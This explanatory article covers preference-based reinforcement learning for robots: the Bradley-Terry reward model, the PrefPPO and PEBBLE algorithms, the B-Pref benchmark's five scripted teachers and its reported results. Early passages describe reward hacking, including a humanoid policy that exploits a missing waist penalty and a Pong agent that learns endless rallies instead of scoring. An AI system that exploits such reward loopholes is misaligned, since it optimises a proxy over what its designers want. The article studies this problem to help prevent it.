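# Simulated teachers, label noise and query selection in robot preference learning

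## Learning a robot's reward from comparisons

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a robot is trained using a teacher that repeatedly compares two short clips of the robot's behaviour and picks the better one. The method grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. There, an engineer writes the reward function, a formula that gives a number for every state the robot can be in (its joint angles, its speed, the position of the object in front of it) and every action it can take there. A learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the total reward. The preference-based version instead fits a reward function to the teacher's choices and trains the policy on that.

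The robot will eventually learn from people, but people are slow and their time costs money. Researchers therefore mostly test new methods with a scripted teacher, a short program that answers each comparison using a reward function hidden from the robot. How much these tests show about learning from people depends on how the program answers and what mistakes it makes.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

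The reward for a walking robot is usually a weighted sum of terms, such as a bonus for matching the commanded speed and penalties for unwanted joint movements. An engineer tunes the weights. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall on a reward of this kind. At one stage Bora removed the penalty on twisting the waist, because it came from a configuration for a different robot, one that turns at the hips. The resulting policy held the waist at its 45-degree limit on every step. Yet it had a higher average reward than the policy Bora trained after correcting the problem (27.4 against 25.7) and a lower fall rate (2.8% against 5.3%), so an engineer reading only those numbers would have kept the faulty policy.

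When no term in the reward concerns the waist, any slight side benefit of twisting pushes the joint in the same direction, and only the mechanical stop limits how far it turns.

Reward misspecification is any gap between the reward a robot optimises and what people want it to do. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) writes the gap at a state s and action a as Δ(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − R\*(s, a), where R̂ is the reward in use and R\* the true one, and averages the size of Δ over the states and actions that the policy visits. Training changes which states and actions those are, so a reward can be accurate everywhere the robot has been and badly wrong where it goes next. The formula is a little too strict, because doubling every reward produces a large Δ but leaves the best policy unchanged. A gap matters when it changes which behaviour ranks highest.

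*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a 2022 taxonomy of reward misspecification by Pan and colleagues. Misweighting means that the reward has the right terms but the wrong relative weights, an ontological error means that it uses the wrong quantity to measure the right concept, and a scope error means that it measures over too narrow a region or time. The case of Bora's waist would count as misweighting, with one weight set to zero.

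Experienced developers now expect most reward functions to contain exploitable loopholes, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising machine behaviour. Engineers usually respond by watching the robot, patching the reward function and training again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this process as slow, ad hoc and dependent on expertise that many people who know the task lack.

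With comparisons, nobody has to write the reward as a formula. People can often recognise a good gait even if they could never define one. Demonstrations would also avoid the formula, but a person cannot easily demonstrate how a machine with many joints and an inhuman body should move. Nor can a person score every step, since training may take hundreds or thousands of hours of robot experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead used the teacher's answers to train a second neural network, the reward network, to do the scoring. Their teachers gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its environment.

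### The training loop

Most later work uses the same loop. The numbers below come from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that tests these methods on simulated walking robots and robot arms.

1. The robot acts. Its current policy runs in the simulator, and the program stores the states and actions in a buffer.
2. The program cuts segments from that experience and puts them in pairs. A segment is 50 steps long in the walking tasks and 25 in the arm tasks, and both members of a pair have the same length. A query selection rule decides which pairs to ask about; the simplest rule picks at random.
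3. The teacher labels each pair. The label y is (1, 0) if the first segment is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the teacher cannot compare the two, the program throws the query away.
4. The reward network trains on all the labels collected so far.
5. The policy trains on the learned reward. The network now supplies a number at every step with no teacher present.

Then the loop starts again with the improved policy. For Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, a feedback session comes every 20,000 steps. At 100 per session, a budget of 1,000 queries runs out after ten sessions, and the policy keeps training on the reward the network has learned by then.

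Labels are collected repeatedly during training because those from early on cover only what a poor early policy does, and a better policy visits other states. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, the reward network captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on endlessly.

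### From a label to a reward

The teacher says which segment is better and never by how much, so something has to turn choices into numbers. That something is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Let r̂(s, a) be the network's reward for one step, and let R(A) be the sum of r̂ over all the steps of segment A. The model gives the probability that the teacher prefers A to B as

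P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

The probability of preferring A depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B). It is 50% when the totals are equal and rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings determining the chance that one beats the other.

Training then makes the observed labels as probable as possible. For a label y = (y_A, y_B) the cross-entropy loss is

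L = −( y_A · ln P(A ≻ B) + y_B · ln P(B ≻ A) ),

and the network's weights move so as to lower the average of L over the collected labels.

Suppose segments A and B are each 50 steps long, and the network currently gives each step of A a reward of 0.04 and each step of B a reward of 0.02. The totals are R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1. The model converts these into a probability of e² / (e² + e) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%, that the teacher picks A. If the teacher does pick A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. The slope of the loss is −0.27 with respect to R(A) and +0.27 with respect to R(B), so training raises A's total and lowers B's. If each total moved by exactly 0.27, to 2.27 and 0.73, the predicted probability would rise to 82% and the loss fall to 0.19.

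If the label is reversed, the loss becomes −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and the slopes become 0.73 in the wrong direction, nearly three times the pull of the correct label. The further apart the network has placed two segments in the right order, the more strongly a wrong label pulls them back, up to a slope of 1. This is one reason a modest share of wrong labels can do a lot of harm.

Christiano and colleagues reduced the effect by assuming that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9 · P + 0.05. This probability cannot fall below 5%, so a single label adds at most −ln 0.05, about 3, to the loss. Their reason was that people make mistakes at some constant rate, even when one clip is obviously better.

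Under this formula, adding the same constant to every step's reward raises both segments' totals equally and so changes no prediction. The labels therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point, and implementations normalise or bound the network's output. Each label also applies to a whole segment, so it does not identify which of the 50 steps made A better. The network can learn that only from many overlapping comparisons.

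### PrefPPO and PEBBLE

The two algorithms that serve as reference points in this literature differ mostly in how they handle a reward that changes while the policy trains on it.

Christiano and colleagues handled the changing reward by using on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience. For robots they used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can shift the policy. The policy never learns from rewards that an outdated network computed, but the algorithm has to discard its experience after use. They trained three reward networks, each on its own random resample of the labels, and averaged the normalised outputs. They collected a quarter of the comparisons at the start, from an untrained policy, and then asked for labels at a decreasing rate. Lee and colleagues later rebuilt the method as PrefPPO, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer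 on-policy algorithm. Most later papers that compare against the method use this version.

*PEBBLE* (2021), by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, was designed to need fewer queries and less robot experience. Its first change is to begin training with a phase that involves no teacher. An untrained policy moves at random, so its segments look much alike and a teacher can convey very little by comparing them. In this first phase, the robot instead receives an artificial reward for variety, equal to the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state in a set of states it has visited. The reward is higher for unfamiliar states, so the policy learns to visit a wider range of them, which raises the entropy of the states it visits and gives the teacher more varied behavior to compare. In the B-Pref experiments this phase lasts 10,000 steps.

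The second change is to reuse old experience. PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from stored experience however old. Each stored step includes a reward that becomes outdated when the reward network changes, so PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step each time it updates the network. This relabelling makes the reuse stable, but it also means that when wrong labels distort the network, the rewards for all the robot's past experience are immediately distorted too, until better labels correct the network.

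PEBBLE also uses an ensemble of three reward networks. In the B-Pref version, each has three layers of 256 units and a squashing function that keeps every step's reward between −1 and 1, which Lee and colleagues say is for stability. The bound is especially useful when the teacher never errs, because the Bradley-Terry loss on such labels keeps falling as the total rewards of the two compared segments move further apart. Without some limit, the network would keep widening the gap indefinitely. Disagreement among the three networks also gives a rough measure of uncertainty, which some query selection rules use.

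For the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the same exploratory pre-training and query selection as PEBBLE. Differences between the two algorithms' results therefore come mainly from the policy learner and the relabelling, and are weak evidence about the value of pre-training.

### Why programs replaced people

The obvious reason to use a simulated teacher is speed, since a program answers queries at once. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per query on average. The arm tasks in B-Pref use up to 20,000 queries per training run, which would take a person 22 hours to label at four seconds each. Lee and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times because reinforcement learning results vary so much from run to run. With human labellers, that would take more than 200 hours for a single algorithm on a single task.

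Programs also answer consistently, so a researcher using a scripted teacher can change only the error rate, or only the rule for choosing queries, and hold everything else fixed. In the 2017 experiments on robot tasks, the curves for synthetic labels average five runs, while each curve for human labels shows one run. The human curve for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is irregular because a contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

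The most consequential reason to use a scripted teacher is that it lets researchers score the result. When a person's wishes define the task, nobody has a formula for doing this. A scripted teacher answers from the simulator's own reward function, called the ground-truth reward. The robot receives only the teacher's labels, but the researcher can measure how much ground-truth reward it collects once trained.

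This approach assumes that a teacher's preferences come from adding up some reward over the steps of a segment, so that a single number per segment determines every comparison. It also assumes that the teacher can perceive whatever the reward depends on. The standard walking tasks penalise large motor torques, which a scripted teacher can read exactly but a person watching a video cannot see. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque terms for this reason.

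For reward misspecification, the most important assumption is that the ground-truth reward matches what people want. If Bora's faulty formula had been the ground truth, a scripted teacher would have preferred the twisted waist wherever it raised the total, a good algorithm would have learned that preference, and the benchmark would have counted the result as a success. Such tests measure how well a method recovers a known function from comparisons, but not whether comparisons would have kept the robot from optimizing a bad one, which was the reason for asking a teacher.

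Early studies mostly used an oracle teacher, which always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues considered that unrealistic, so they designed B-Pref's teachers to make several kinds of error. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts their scheme to make a scripted labeller more like a person. *MAPL* (2026) instead uses a language model to compare the behaviour of legged robots, and *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method with both scripted and human labels.

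## Five ways a scripted teacher departs from perfect answers

All of B-Pref's imperfect teachers start from the oracle's rule, which picks the segment with the larger total ground-truth reward. Lee and colleagues wrote a single procedure, SimTeacher, with five settings, and made each imperfect teacher by changing one setting from its oracle value. A researcher can then trace a change in the robot's performance to one kind of departure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single setting matches how a real person answers, and note that researchers can combine several to build a more complicated teacher.

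The learning algorithm gets no information about which teacher produced the labels. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to them in every case, and that model is wrong for most of these teachers.

### The SimTeacher procedure

The program receives two segments, A and B, each H steps long. Their ground-truth totals are S(A) and S(B). The program then works through four steps.

1. **Skip test.** If the larger of S(A) and S(B) is below a skip threshold δ_skip, the program returns no label and the query is over.
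2. **Equality test.** If S(A) and S(B) differ by less than an equality threshold δ_equal, the program returns the tie label (0.5, 0.5) and the query is over.
3. **Noisy choice.** Otherwise the program computes a weighted total for each segment, W = Σ γ^(H−t) · r(s_t, a_t), summing over steps t = 1 to H. It then picks A with probability

   P(A ≻ B) = exp(β·W(A)) / (exp(β·W(A)) + exp(β·W(B))).
4. **Accidental flip.** With probability ε, the program reverses the choice it has just made.

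The formula in step 3 is the Bradley-Terry model with two additions. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of earlier steps. At γ = 1 every step counts equally, so W equals S. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the larger total. At β = 0 it picks either segment with equal probability, and as β goes to infinity it always picks the one with the larger total. The oracle is SimTeacher with β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds at zero.

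The order of the steps matters when settings are combined. The skip and tie tests use undiscounted totals even when γ is below 1, so a teacher with a discount and an equality threshold would declare ties using undiscounted totals but choose using discounted ones. The flip comes last, so it never affects a tie or a skipped query.

The definitions as printed have two edge cases. If two segments have exactly equal totals, the oracle's formula gives the label to the second one. Exact ties are rare with the finely graded rewards of the B-Pref tasks, but according to *dm_control* (2020), the suite of simulated robots that includes the walking tasks also has tasks whose reward is always 0 or 1. On those tasks, an oracle would often choose the second segment only because of its position. The other edge case is that a skip threshold of zero turns off the skip test only if rewards cannot be negative.

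### One pair, six teachers

Take two segments of five steps with these ground-truth rewards:

- A: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1
- B: 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9

The reward formula for Walker, the two-legged robot, gives an idea of what such numbers look like on screen. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write it out as the product of a posture term and a speed term. A robot standing upright and still earns 1/6 per step, one walking upright at a metre per second earns 1, and one on the ground earns little however fast it slides. So A could be a robot that walks well and then trips, and B one that starts badly and ends in a good walk. (Five steps of Walker last an eighth of a second, so these are toy segments.)

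The totals are S(A) = 3.0 and S(B) = 2.7. The oracle picks A.

**Stoc**, short for stochastic, has β = 1. The totals differ by 0.3, so it picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or 57%, which is only slightly better than chance. With a gap of 3 it would pick the better segment about 95% of the time, and with a gap of 10 it would err about once in 22,000 queries.

**Mistake** has ε = 0.1, so it picks A 90% of the time, whether A's lead is 0.001 or 1,000. Lee and colleagues' appendix lists ε as 0 for this teacher, which would make it an oracle, but that looks like a slip, since their main text gives 0.1. The error rate is twice the one Christiano and colleagues built into their learner, which assumed that 10% of answers were random and so 5% were wrong. Later papers use the same name for different error rates, so the name alone doesn't specify ε. Cao and colleagues use 10% and 15%, and *RIME*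 (2024), which introduces a method for learning from noisy labels, uses 10%, 20% and 30%.

**Myopic** has γ = 0.9. The five steps get weights of 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the weighted totals are about 2.26 for A and 2.36 for B. Since β is infinite, Myopic picks B every time.

The name is a little misleading. Lee and colleagues count the exponent back from the last step, giving the end of a video clip the most weight, because a person may remember the end best. Short-sightedness usually means caring too much about what comes soonest, which in a clip would put the weight on the opening steps.

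A discount of 0.9 has a mild effect over five steps but a strong one over a 50-step walking segment, where the first step has a weight of 0.9^49, or 0.006, about 1/175 that of the last. The first half of the segment carries less than 7% of the total weight, and the last ten steps carry 65%. A control step in Walker lasts 0.025 seconds, so those ten steps are the final quarter of a second of a 1.25-second clip. In a 25-step arm segment, the first step still has a weight of 0.08, and the first 12 steps carry about a fifth of the total. The same γ therefore makes Myopic a more extreme teacher for walking than for arm tasks.

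**Equal** and **Skip** each switch on one of the two thresholds. Tasks differ in the size of their rewards, so no fixed threshold would suit them all, and Lee and colleagues made it adapt to the robot's current performance:

δ = (H / T) · R_avg · 0.1

Here T is the length of an episode (one full attempt at the task) and R_avg is the current policy's average total reward per episode. The product of the first two factors is the reward an average segment would earn, so the threshold is a tenth of that.

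Suppose episodes last 100 steps and the policy averages a return of 80. An average five-step segment then earns 4.0, and the threshold is 0.4. A and B differ by 0.3, so Equal declares a tie. Skip answers because the larger total, 3.0, is far above 0.4, and it picks A.

Dividing everything by H expresses the rule in average reward per step. Equal declares a tie when the two segments' averages differ by less than a tenth of the policy's average, and Skip refuses a pair when both segments average less than that tenth. When rewards are capped at 1, as on Walker, Skip can refuse a pair only if both segments average below 0.1 per step, so it would not refuse A and B however much the policy improved.

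The threshold rises as the robot improves. On Walker, with 50-step segments and 1,000-step episodes, it is 0.25 when the policy averages a return of 50 and 4.5 when it averages 900. Two segments with totals of 20 and 22 would get a definite answer early in training and a tie near the end. At the start, when the policy's return is almost zero, the threshold is too, and both teachers behave like the oracle.

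Skip's test depends only on how good the better segment is. The teacher will therefore compare two excellent segments that are nearly identical, but will skip two hopeless ones even if the robot fails in completely different ways. Lee and colleagues at one point describe Skip as passing over pairs with similar behaviour, but that is closer to Equal.

The table shows all six teachers' answers. The last column shows their answers when every reward is ten times larger, including the rewards used to compute the policy's average return.

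| Teacher | Departure from the oracle | Answer on A and B | Answer with rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | A | A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | A 57%, B 43% | A 95%, B 5% |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A 90%, B 10% | A 90%, B 10% |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B | B |
| Equal | δ_equal = 0.4 (4 after scaling) | tie | tie |
| Skip | δ_skip = 0.4 (4 after scaling) | A | A |

### β means nothing without a reward scale

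Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best behaviour and the ratio of A's total to B's unchanged, but it raises Stoc's probability of preferring A from 57% to 95%. Stoc's formula depends only on β times the gap between the totals, which grows from 0.3 to 3, so the change has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 10. The other teachers behave as before, because they depend only on which total is larger or on a threshold that grows with the rewards.

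Lee and colleagues adapted the thresholds to each task's reward scale but left β at 1 for all of them. Rewards in B-Pref's walking tasks run from 0 to 1 per step. Its arm tasks come from Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Meta-World's current rewards run from 0 to 10 per step, according to *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025).

At β = 1, Stoc picks the better segment 95% of the time when the segments' total rewards differ by about 2.9. Over a 50-step walking segment, that is an average difference of 0.06 per step, or 6% of the reward's range. Over a 25-step arm segment, it is 0.12 per step, which is only 1.2% of the range. Relative to the reward range, Stoc is therefore five times as sensitive to differences on the arm task as on the walking task, although the results use the same name for both.

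Changes to Meta-World's reward functions make this worse. McLean and colleagues report that its maintainers at some point replaced the original reward functions with new ones, one of several undocumented changes. On the task of picking up an object and placing it at a goal, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step on success and the new one reaches 10. McLean and colleagues are concerned that papers compared scores across the two versions. With a scripted teacher at β = 1, the labels would also change with the version. On the old reward, Stoc would be practically an oracle for any pair in which one segment shows success.

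Segment length matters in the same way, because differences in reward add up over more steps. In the arm tasks, Cao and colleagues and *RIME* use segments of 50 steps, twice the length in B-Pref. If one segment earns 0.06 more reward per step, a teacher with β = 1 picks it 82% of the time over 25 steps and 95% over 50.

A discount has the opposite effect. At γ = 0.9 the weights on 50 steps sum to about 10 instead of 50, so a teacher with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 would be much noisier than Stoc as well as myopic. It would pick A over B 47% of the time, with noise hiding most of its bias.

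Stoc's error rate varies even within one task. Early in Walker's training, two segments might earn totals of 2 and 3, and Stoc would pick the better one 73% of the time. Later, the totals might be 40 and 45, and it would be right more than 99% of the time. The error rate also depends on the query selection rule, because a rule that favours close pairs will get more wrong answers from the same teacher. The share of labels that disagree with the oracle on the pairs shown would be a more useful number than β.

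### Asking the same question again

It is tempting to treat all five departures as amounts of one thing, call it unreliability. They come apart if the robot puts the same pair to the same teacher several times. (B-Pref's robots do not deliberately do this, but it is a useful way to see the differences.)

Stoc and Mistake can give different answers to the same pair on different occasions. Taking the majority of three answers cuts Mistake's error on A and B from 10% to 2.8%, but it only cuts Stoc's from 43% to 39%. Bringing Stoc's error down to 5% would take about 120 repetitions. On a pair with a gap of 10, one answer from Stoc is enough, while Mistake still errs 10% of the time. Stoc errs more often than Mistake when the gap is below about 2.2.

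It makes sense to call Mistake's errors accidents because, like hitting the wrong key, they have nothing to do with how hard the comparison is. According to Cao and colleagues, Stoc is unbiased and noisy on close pairs, whereas Mistake corrupts easy and hard pairs alike and produces labels that no reward function can explain.

A flexible enough network can fit nearly any single label, but no reward can match the frequencies of the Mistake teacher's labels. Suppose segment A is better than B, and B is better than C. Mistake prefers A to B with odds of 9 to 1, and B to C with the same odds. In the Bradley-Terry model, reward gaps add up, so odds multiply, and a network that matches both preferences must give A over C odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%. Mistake picks A over C 90% of the time, so at least one of the network's predictions will be off, whatever totals it assigns to the three segments.

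Myopic answers B every time, so repeating the query only makes the learner more confident in an answer the oracle would reject. Lowering β in the learner's model is a poor remedy for this bias. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) make the general point about language models, which also learn from comparisons. They write that a fixed β treats every departure from the true reward as uniform random noise and leaves no room for systematic bias.

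Their solution gives each label its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the label, and β is set to logistic(k · (θ − D)), where θ sets the level of suspicion at which labels start to lose weight and k sets how abruptly they lose it. β lies between 0 and 1 and falls as D rises, so a suspicious label has little effect on the learned reward. By default, their training data contained three biased labels for every sound one, so collecting more of the same data would only entrench the bias. With Myopic, an ideal detector of this kind could remove the effect of the label on A and B, but it could not reverse the label to favor A, because β is never negative.

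Myopic's answers also don't fit the learner's model because they depend on the order of steps, which the reward network ignores. The network scores each step from its state and action alone and then adds up the scores, so it must give a segment and its reversal the same total. Suppose A's five steps were reversed, starting with the trip and ending in the good walk. The weighted total would be 2.65, so Myopic would prefer this segment to B, even though it preferred B to the original A. The network can't match both preferences, because B's total can't be both above and below the total that A and its reversal share. Myopic's consistent timing bias therefore has partly the same effect on the network as noise, even though the teacher contains no randomness.

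The Equal and Skip teachers sometimes abstain. Equal's answers change with the robot's progress, never at random. If it is asked about A and B again at the same moment in training, it declares the same tie. It would have picked A much earlier, when the policy's average return was below 60, because the threshold was then less than the gap of 0.3.

The two kinds of abstention also affect the learner differently. A tie is a label that the network trains on, and the loss on it is smallest when the network gives both segments the same total. When Skip refuses a query, nothing enters the data. The refusal indicates that both segments are bad, but the training loop discards that information along with the query. Every refusal also uses up part of the query budget, because each session has a fixed number of queries and refused ones are not replaced.

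### Which of the five are errors

In discussing their results, Lee and colleagues group Oracle, Equal and Skip as teachers that give correct labels, and Mistake and Stoc as teachers that can give wrong ones. Myopic appears in neither group. The grouping describes individual labels reasonably well, but it is less convincing as an account of what a learner can recover from many of them.

Mistake is the easy case because a label it flips is wrong in every sense.

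Stoc is harder. Each time it picks B over A, the label contradicts the ground-truth reward. Over many queries, though, the frequency of those contradictions shows how far apart the segments are, which an oracle never reveals, as its answer is the same for a gap of 0.3 and a gap of 30. Stoc is also the one imperfect teacher that answers exactly as the learner's model assumes. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough network, training on its answers would recover the ground-truth reward up to a constant, in the right proportions. (PEBBLE's network is not quite flexible enough. Its output spans only 2 per step, which covers the walking tasks' range of 1 but not the arm tasks' range of 10.)

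Stoc's wrong answers also lose little reward on average. The expected loss from one answer is the reward gap d between the two segments times the chance of error, or d / (1 + e^d), which never exceeds 0.28 units. For Mistake the expected loss is 0.1 · d, which has no upper limit. On two Walker segments 20 units apart, the expected loss is 2 units for Mistake and almost zero for Stoc.

Equal never prefers the worse segment, and its labels can fairly be called correct while its threshold is small. This is harder to defend as the threshold grows. When Walker's policy averages 900, Equal declares ties on gaps of up to 4.5, yet at a gap of 4.5 even Stoc, which makes random errors, picks the better segment 99% of the time. Each such tie trains the network to treat unequal segments as equal. Skip never gives a false label, but it loses queries, along with any comparison between bad and worse behaviour,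 which might have taught a still-failing robot something.

For the remaining teacher, Myopic, the answer depends on what the reward is supposed to represent. B-Pref scores the trained robot on the plain sum of rewards, so by that measure choosing B is wrong, and collecting more labels does not correct the error. But A ends with the robot tripping and B ends with it walking. Someone who cared about whether the robot was still on its feet could defend choosing B, and might object that the steps should not be weighted equally. Results on the benchmark cannot settle this, because it defines "better" as having a higher plain sum.

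In practice, Myopic differs from the oracle only when the reward changes within a segment. If a robot walks steadily in both segments, discounting shrinks both totals by the same factor, so Myopic ranks them as the oracle does. It differs from the oracle when the robot stumbles or recovers and, in the arm tasks, when the arm reaches or loses its object.

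## What the B-Pref benchmark measures and what it found

B-Pref tests how well a robot performs after a fixed number of comparisons, and how much worse it performs when the teacher errs. Lee and colleagues wanted researchers to test new methods on the same tasks with the same teachers so they could compare results. Later papers changed much of the benchmark, though they kept the teachers' names.

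### Four tasks and one score

Two of the tasks involve walking, one with Walker and one with the four-legged Quadruped. The other two come from Meta-World, where a robot arm has to press a button (Button Press) or sweep an object into a hole (Sweep Into). In all four, the robot receives its state as numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than as camera images. The ground-truth rewards are dense, meaning they reflect progress at nearly every step, even when the robot is far from succeeding. With images or rare rewards, a robot might fail because it could not interpret the picture or never came across a reward, so its failure would be weak evidence about preference learning.

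On the walking tasks, the score is the normalised return:

average return after training on the teacher's answers / average return after training on the ground-truth reward

A score of 1 means the robot lost nothing by learning from comparisons. On the arm tasks, Lee and colleagues instead measure how often the arm succeeds, as defined by Meta-World.

They run everything ten times and report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs and averages the rest. This makes a small sample less erratic, but it also hides occasional disasters. If a robot learned to walk in eight runs and fell over in the other two, the interquartile mean would be nearly perfect. Someone deciding whether to trust a learned reward would want to know about those two runs. (The ordinary mean, which does count them, is in the appendix.)

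The budgets are 500, 1,000 or 2,000 queries on the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks. At four seconds per query, a person would need between 33 minutes and a little over two hours to label one walking run, and up to 22 hours to label an arm run. The arm tasks also spread their queries over 200 sessions, so the person would have to keep returning for a few minutes at a time. Testing one algorithm on one arm task at the full budget, with six teachers and ten runs for each, would take about 1,300 hours of labelling.

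### Results by teacher

Lee and colleagues present their main results as charts. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) reran the experiments with B-Pref's code as a baseline for their own method, and their paper, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, is the best source for numbers. Their score differs slightly because they average the ratio over all of training, whereas B-Pref's charts show performance once training has levelled off. A robot that learns slowly but well therefore does worse on their measure.

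The table gives their averages for PEBBLE. They call the Stoc teacher "noisy".

| Task and queries | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Stoc | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Walker, 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Quadruped, 500 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Quadruped, 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
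| Quadruped, 2,000 | 0.94 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Button Press, 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Sweep Into, 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Sweep Into, 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The Mistake teacher, which reverses one label in ten, has the lowest score in seven of the nine rows. On Quadruped, going from 500 to 2,000 queries raises the oracle's score from 0.56 to 0.94, but Mistake's only from 0.48 to 0.55. The errors do less harm on Walker, where doubling the number of queries more than makes up for them.

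Stoc is about as harmful as Mistake on Quadruped but much less harmful on the arm tasks, probably in part because the arm tasks' larger reward scale makes Stoc more reliable there. Lee and colleagues conclude that both algorithms often do badly when the teacher can give wrong labels, but this holds more consistently for Mistake than for Stoc.

The row for Sweep Into with 10,000 queries looks odd, because Stoc does best and the oracle does worse than every teacher except Mistake. Perhaps a few random answers on close pairs help, but the oracle does best again with 20,000 queries, so bad luck in its ten runs seems at least as likely.

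Myopic usually costs a little. This fits with its labels differing from the oracle's only when the reward changes within a segment.

PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks in Lee and colleagues' comparison, with the largest gaps on the arm tasks. Metcalf and colleagues also found PEBBLE well ahead on Button Press with an oracle and 10,000 queries (0.66 against 0.18). But with 500 queries, they found PrefPPO ahead on Walker (0.95 against 0.74) and Quadruped (0.80 against 0.56), and it stayed ahead with 100 and 50 queries.

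This reversal may be partly due to the denominator of the normalised return. Metcalf and colleagues trained both underlying policy learners on the true reward, and if they divided each algorithm's return by that of its own learner, the two scores are on different scales. Suppose soft actor-critic averages 900 on the true reward and PPO averages 600. A PEBBLE robot that averages 666 then scores 0.74, and a PrefPPO robot that averages 570 scores 0.95, although it walks worse. A normalised return is good for comparing teachers under one algorithm but less good for comparing algorithms.

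### Can a tie be worth more than a right answer?

Lee and colleagues found it striking that the robot learned better from Equal and Skip than from the oracle on Quadruped, their harder walking task. This seems strange at first because the oracle answers every question correctly, while the other two withhold some of its answers.

Metcalf and colleagues' results agree, but their runs vary a lot. With 2,000 queries, Equal leads the oracle by about 1.7 standard errors (the typical size of a difference that arises by chance), and Skip leads it by about 0.9. Mistake trails the oracle by about five standard errors, so the evidence that wrong labels do harm is much stronger than the evidence that ties help.

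*RIME* includes another rerun, with five runs per teacher. PEBBLE's average return on Quadruped was 620 with the oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. The order was reversed for MRN, a later algorithm tested alongside it, which averaged 683 with the oracle, 667 with Equal and 653 with Skip. If the effect is real, it may depend on the algorithm.

For Equal, there is at least a plausible mechanism. If two segments have total rewards of 20.0 and 20.1, the oracle's label trains the network to keep widening the gap between them, so the network learns to exaggerate a trivial difference. Equal labels the pair a tie, and a network that fits that label gets the difference wrong by only 0.1.

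Skip's results are harder to explain because Skip only removes labels. Under B-Pref's rule, it removes them when both segments are bad, so a larger share of the remaining comparisons involve decent walking, which may help. Metcalf and colleagues, however, describe their Skip teacher as discarding a random 10% of the queries. That would make it the oracle with 10% fewer labels, and there is no reason to expect it to do better. Yet in their results Skip is ahead of the oracle on Quadruped at all four budgets they tried, from 250 to 2,000.

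They used B-Pref's code, so the description could be a misreading of the 0.1 that sets the skip threshold. If the description is accurate, leads of this size can arise by chance.

Their description of Equal also differs from the original, but the rule is the same on the walking tasks. They set the threshold at 0.5% of the average return. B-Pref's threshold is a tenth of the average segment's return, and a 50-step segment is a twentieth of a 1,000-step episode, so this is also 0.5% of the average return.

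### Label smoothing and feedback schedules

Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a simple defence against wrong labels. It replaces a label of 1 with 0.95 and a label of 0 with 0.05, so that training does not push the network's predicted probabilities all the way to 1 or 0. In five runs on Walker with the Mistake teacher and 500 queries, smoothing improved performance only marginally. *RIME* also reports little effect for PEBBLE at a 30% error rate, where Walker's average return was 425 with smoothing and 431 without.

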